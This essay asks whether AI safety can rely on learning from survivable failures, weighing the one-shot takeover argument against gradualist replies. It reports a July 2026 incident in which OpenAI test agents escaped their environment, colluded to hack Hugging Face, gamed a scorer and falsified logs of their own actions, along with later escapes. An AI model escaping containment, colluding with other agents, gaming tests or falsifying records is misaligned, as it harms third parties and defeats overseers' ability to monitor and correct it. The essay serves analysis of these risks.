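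His argument also depends on who has to survive. Reason's sympathetic review, *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, describes large numbers of people making small forays into the unknown. Some of them "come to grief", and society learns about the hazards. Society survives this process, but some of the people may die. According to a 1988 review from the Cato Institute, a technology is least acceptable when it benefits many people and concentrates the harm on a few victims. The review recommends spreading the financial losses from accidents, which helps people who have lost a house but does little for those who have been killed.

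The more serious objection is that people cannot learn from an error that kills everyone, and some people fear that superintelligence could lead to such an error. Wildavsky had already accepted the principle in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, where Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. *Searching for Safety* also accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

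Even then, caution isn't always the safer choice, because the existing danger may be ruinous too. Suppose a society faces a 0.1% risk of ruin every year, which adds up to about 9.5% over a century. If a single trial with a 2% risk of ruin would remove that danger for good, the trial is worth running. But the society can't establish the 2% figure by running the trial repeatedly and counting the disasters. It has to rely on theory or on safer trials, and safer trials can mislead, as the record of valves in Earth orbit did about their behavior on the way to Mars.

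## Can AI safety proceed by trial and error?

People who argue about AI safety rarely mention Palchinsky, but much of their disagreement is about his second and third rules, that is, whether AI developers can keep their failures survivable and whether they can learn enough from the failures they survive. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. Developers work on it mostly by training a model, looking for bad behaviour, changing the training and testing again. Some researchers think this method will stop working on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

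### The one-shot argument

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risks as those that threaten to wipe out Earth's intelligent life or to limit its potential permanently and drastically. He argued that people can't handle such risks by trial and error, because nobody would get to learn from the error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a well-known pessimist about AI, put the same point at the centre of his case in 2022 and defended it at length in 2026. His argument runs roughly as follows:

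1. Some failures of a sufficiently capable AI would be irreversible, because it could kill everyone or take control for good.
2. Until developers build such an AI, all their lessons come from systems too weak to cause a failure of that kind.
3. Those lessons may not hold for the stronger system.
4. So the developers' methods have to work the first time it matters.

This makes superintelligence a one-shot problem, because a serious enough failure would prevent a second attempt. The second premise is nearly true by definition, so most of the dispute is about the first and third.

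Yudkowsky supports the third premise partly by arguing that a capable AI can tell when it is worth misbehaving. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, since a thief would wait for the billion. He also expects some problems to appear only in very capable systems. To study these early, researchers would have to predict them, reproduce them in a weaker system and find solutions that still work in the stronger one. Engineers who understood the physics very well still lost the Mars Observer to conditions they hadn't reproduced on the ground. Yudkowsky thinks the jump to superintelligence is far larger than the one from a test chamber to space.

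His main analogy is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its border in 1929. French commanders left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because they thought an army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to move up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through too quickly for the French to respond, and France fell. The French had learned a lot from the First World War, and some of their own war games had pointed to the danger, but once the Germans attacked it was too late to extend the forts.

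The analogy shows that experienced people can fail at a one-shot problem, but not how often. Some of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that Germany also had only one shot at the invasion, and its plan worked. An AI trying to seize power might also get only one chance, although stopping one AI wouldn't necessarily stop the next.

Yudkowsky argues that experiments on weaker systems won't teach us enough, though critics often take him to mean that they teach nothing. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a superintelligence could go wrong in 20 independent ways, and work on weaker systems has a 95% chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance of fixing all 20 is only 36%. If the work is 99% reliable, the chance rises to 82%. But if only one in ten of the unfixed flaws would be irreversible, the chance of avoiding disaster is 90% even at 95% reliability. Nobody knows the real numbers, and reasonable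 guesses lead to very different conclusions.

### How much carries over

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he objects to inferring from this that researchers can't learn from earlier tries. He expects them to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments" and to use ordinary research methods. Several people who discussed Yudkowsky's 2026 defence concluded that the two sides disagree mainly about how far lessons from safe trials hold in the dangerous case.

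Christiano expects more of the methods developed on weak systems to work on stronger ones, because he thinks developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. Yudkowsky imagines those methods having to survive a drastic jump in intelligence, but Christiano sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that requires one. He also thinks researchers can study deception, in which an AI behaves well only to fool its makers, before it becomes lethal. They lose anyway if they fail to solve it, but solving it would let them study the problems it would have hidden.

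Gradual training makes each jump in capability smaller, which should help if dangerous behaviour also develops gradually. But some system will still be the first that could do irreversible harm, and its makers may not know which one it is.

Christiano also concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so "reality won't 'force us' to solve alignment until it's too late". He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for science. It weakens the case for relying on trial and error, because the market tests whether a product is useful, and a badly aligned system can pass that test. Repeating the test won't help, as with the early studies of textbooks.

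### Whether there has to be a critical try

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has asked whether the critical try has to happen at all. He defines the critical try as the first time AI could take over if it tried, so that people's safety depends on its motives rather than its abilities. One AI might reach that position alone, or a group might reach it by coordinating. Many AIs might also disempower people by seeking power separately, at about the same time or over a longer period.

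Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever in this position, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it. This would make failure survivable in Harford's sense. But people may need other powerful AIs to stop it, and those might join in. One remedy is to decouple the AIs by preventing them from communicating without supervision. Carlsmith expects that to be hard with highly superintelligent systems.

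He also points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in conditions similar enough to the real ones. His main worry is that AI may not allow this kind of practice.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who doubt that superintelligence is imminent, challenge the first premise more directly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world slowly, as people and organisations adopt it, and that society should respond mainly by becoming more resilient. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few developers, partly because doing so creates single points of failure.

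Their emphasis on resilience is close to Wildavsky's. If change is slow and no AI gains overwhelming power, people will usually have time to correct their mistakes. Resilience is worth having even if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, because a better-defended society can survive failures by more capable systems. But resilience only raises the level of capability at which failure becomes irreversible. To reject the first premise, one has to believe that AI will never reach that level, which a good record of recovering from smaller failures can't establish.

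### Failures nobody sees

People can learn from a survivable failure only if someone notices it. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that humanity probably survives if developers can see problems and keep fixing them, so the cases to worry about are those where this process fails. It can fail because fixing only the visible problems favours systems whose problems are hidden. Similarly, a manager who punishes every reported mistake may lead employees to report fewer mistakes without making fewer.

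This is a failure of selection, and it can happen without a sudden leap to superintelligence. If a company trains a model to produce answers that reviewers approve of, the model may learn to be right, or to seem right in ways the reviewers can't check. Further training may then reward the wrong thing. Wentworth's point means that a falling count of known failures is weak evidence of safety unless someone has an independent way to find the hidden ones. It doesn't show that hidden problems will be common.

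### Postponing failure until it is worse

Safety work may also do harm by succeeding for a while. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare it to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. The chalk helps her climb higher, so she dies instead of breaking a few bones. Their argument about AI has four premises:

- a safety failure is certain to happen;
- the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be;
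- safety measures mean AI is likely to be more powerful when it first fails;
- people shouldn't do things that they expect to make the outcome worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide AI safety. The philosophers present this conclusion as a puzzle and invite readers who dislike it to say which premise is false.

The weakest assumption is that failure is certain. Suppose failure would do 10 units of harm without safety work and 30 with it, because the AI would be more powerful. If failure is certain either way, safety work triples the expected harm. If safety work also cuts the chance of failure to 25%, the expected harm falls to 7.5 units. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the potential harm may grow without limit, while safety always depends on fallible people and can't become perfect. If they are right about both, the sensible response is surely to stop building more powerful systems,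 and they mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as one possible consequence.

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, which excludes the smaller failures that Harford would want people to learn from. They answer those who hope to learn from failure by arguing that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. This leaves out the possibility that one fall changes whether anyone climbs again. They admit they have no decisive reply to someone who thinks a bad first failure would end the climbing for good but a milder one would not. They also concede that some measures, such as handles fixed to the rock, make a fall both less likely and less harmful. Many of the safeguards that AI developers use are meant to do both, and a break-in in July 2026 tested several of them.

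### The break-in of July 2026

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents got out of the test environment, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know about the Hugging Face breach until a week after it happened.

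OpenAI let three outsiders investigate at the company for six days: two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

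At least three protections had failed. The barriers didn't contain the agents, the monitoring didn't alert OpenAI in time, and the agents' training didn't stop them from doing something they recognised as wrong.

The break-in supports Christiano in one respect. Agents worked together to deceive a test while they were far too weak to take over the world, and researchers could study more than a thousand transcripts of them doing it. It is less encouraging for Carlsmith's hope of keeping AIs apart, since these agents were supposed to be apart. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that Greenblatt's main lesson was that nobody has a good way to understand or oversee what large groups of agents are doing. However, most of the agents in the test never found the others, so the 1,200 are not typical.

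Wentworth's concern also turned out to be realistic. At least 20% of the agents in Wijk and colleagues' data expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. Wherever the agents explained why, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. They also didn't seem interested in disguising their written reasoning, which helped the investigators enormously. Agents trying to deceive the investigators might have left much less evidence.

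### What OpenAI changed

In August OpenAI began a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. TechSpot reported that the company also held back its largest planned training run while smaller runs tested the safeguards. This approach closely follows the rule on survivability, but it depends on the small runs revealing what would go wrong in the large one. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to document the safety of a major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company hopes such documents will become full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that other dangerous industries use. It admits that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability",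 which is a milder version of Yudkowsky's third premise.

OpenAI had made further changes by 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), it now trains models without live internet access and monitors everything its most capable research models do. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before employees can use the model and another before its public release. The company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The output of its most capable research models also stops if the halting system becomes unavailable. This avoids the weakness of Viking 1's backup, which depended on the part that had failed.

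In September, OpenAI's monitors detected a research model that had gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It had taken a week to learn of the July breach, so it had evidently learned something about detection, but its barriers had failed again within about ten weeks. OpenAI now has teams of its own models try to break out. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it can't show that a stronger model would fail to break out.

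There seem to be plenty of failures to learn from. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, cites at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped test environments. None has led OpenAI to pause work on more capable models for more than a few weeks, which fits the suspicion that mild failures don't end the climbing. But they did lead to real safeguards, which the climber analogy leaves out. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and added that it might be the last one people get.

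### Limits in steps

At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would have to be shared because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. They would rise in steps, and before each step developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but does not specify the threshold or how to pass.

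The proposal would in effect replace one large jump with several smaller ones and require feedback between them. If Christiano is right that dangerous behaviour develops gradually, this should help a great deal. It wouldn't remove the one-shot problem, because one of the steps could still be the first where failure is irreversible. The evidence for taking that step would have to come from earlier steps.

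The developers would also need to agree on how to measure a step. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, … , p_N to the successive words of a passage, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

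But predicting text well is only part of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it much better at predicting text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous. A model's perplexity also wouldn't show whether it was inclined to join other agents in an attack, as hundreds did in July.
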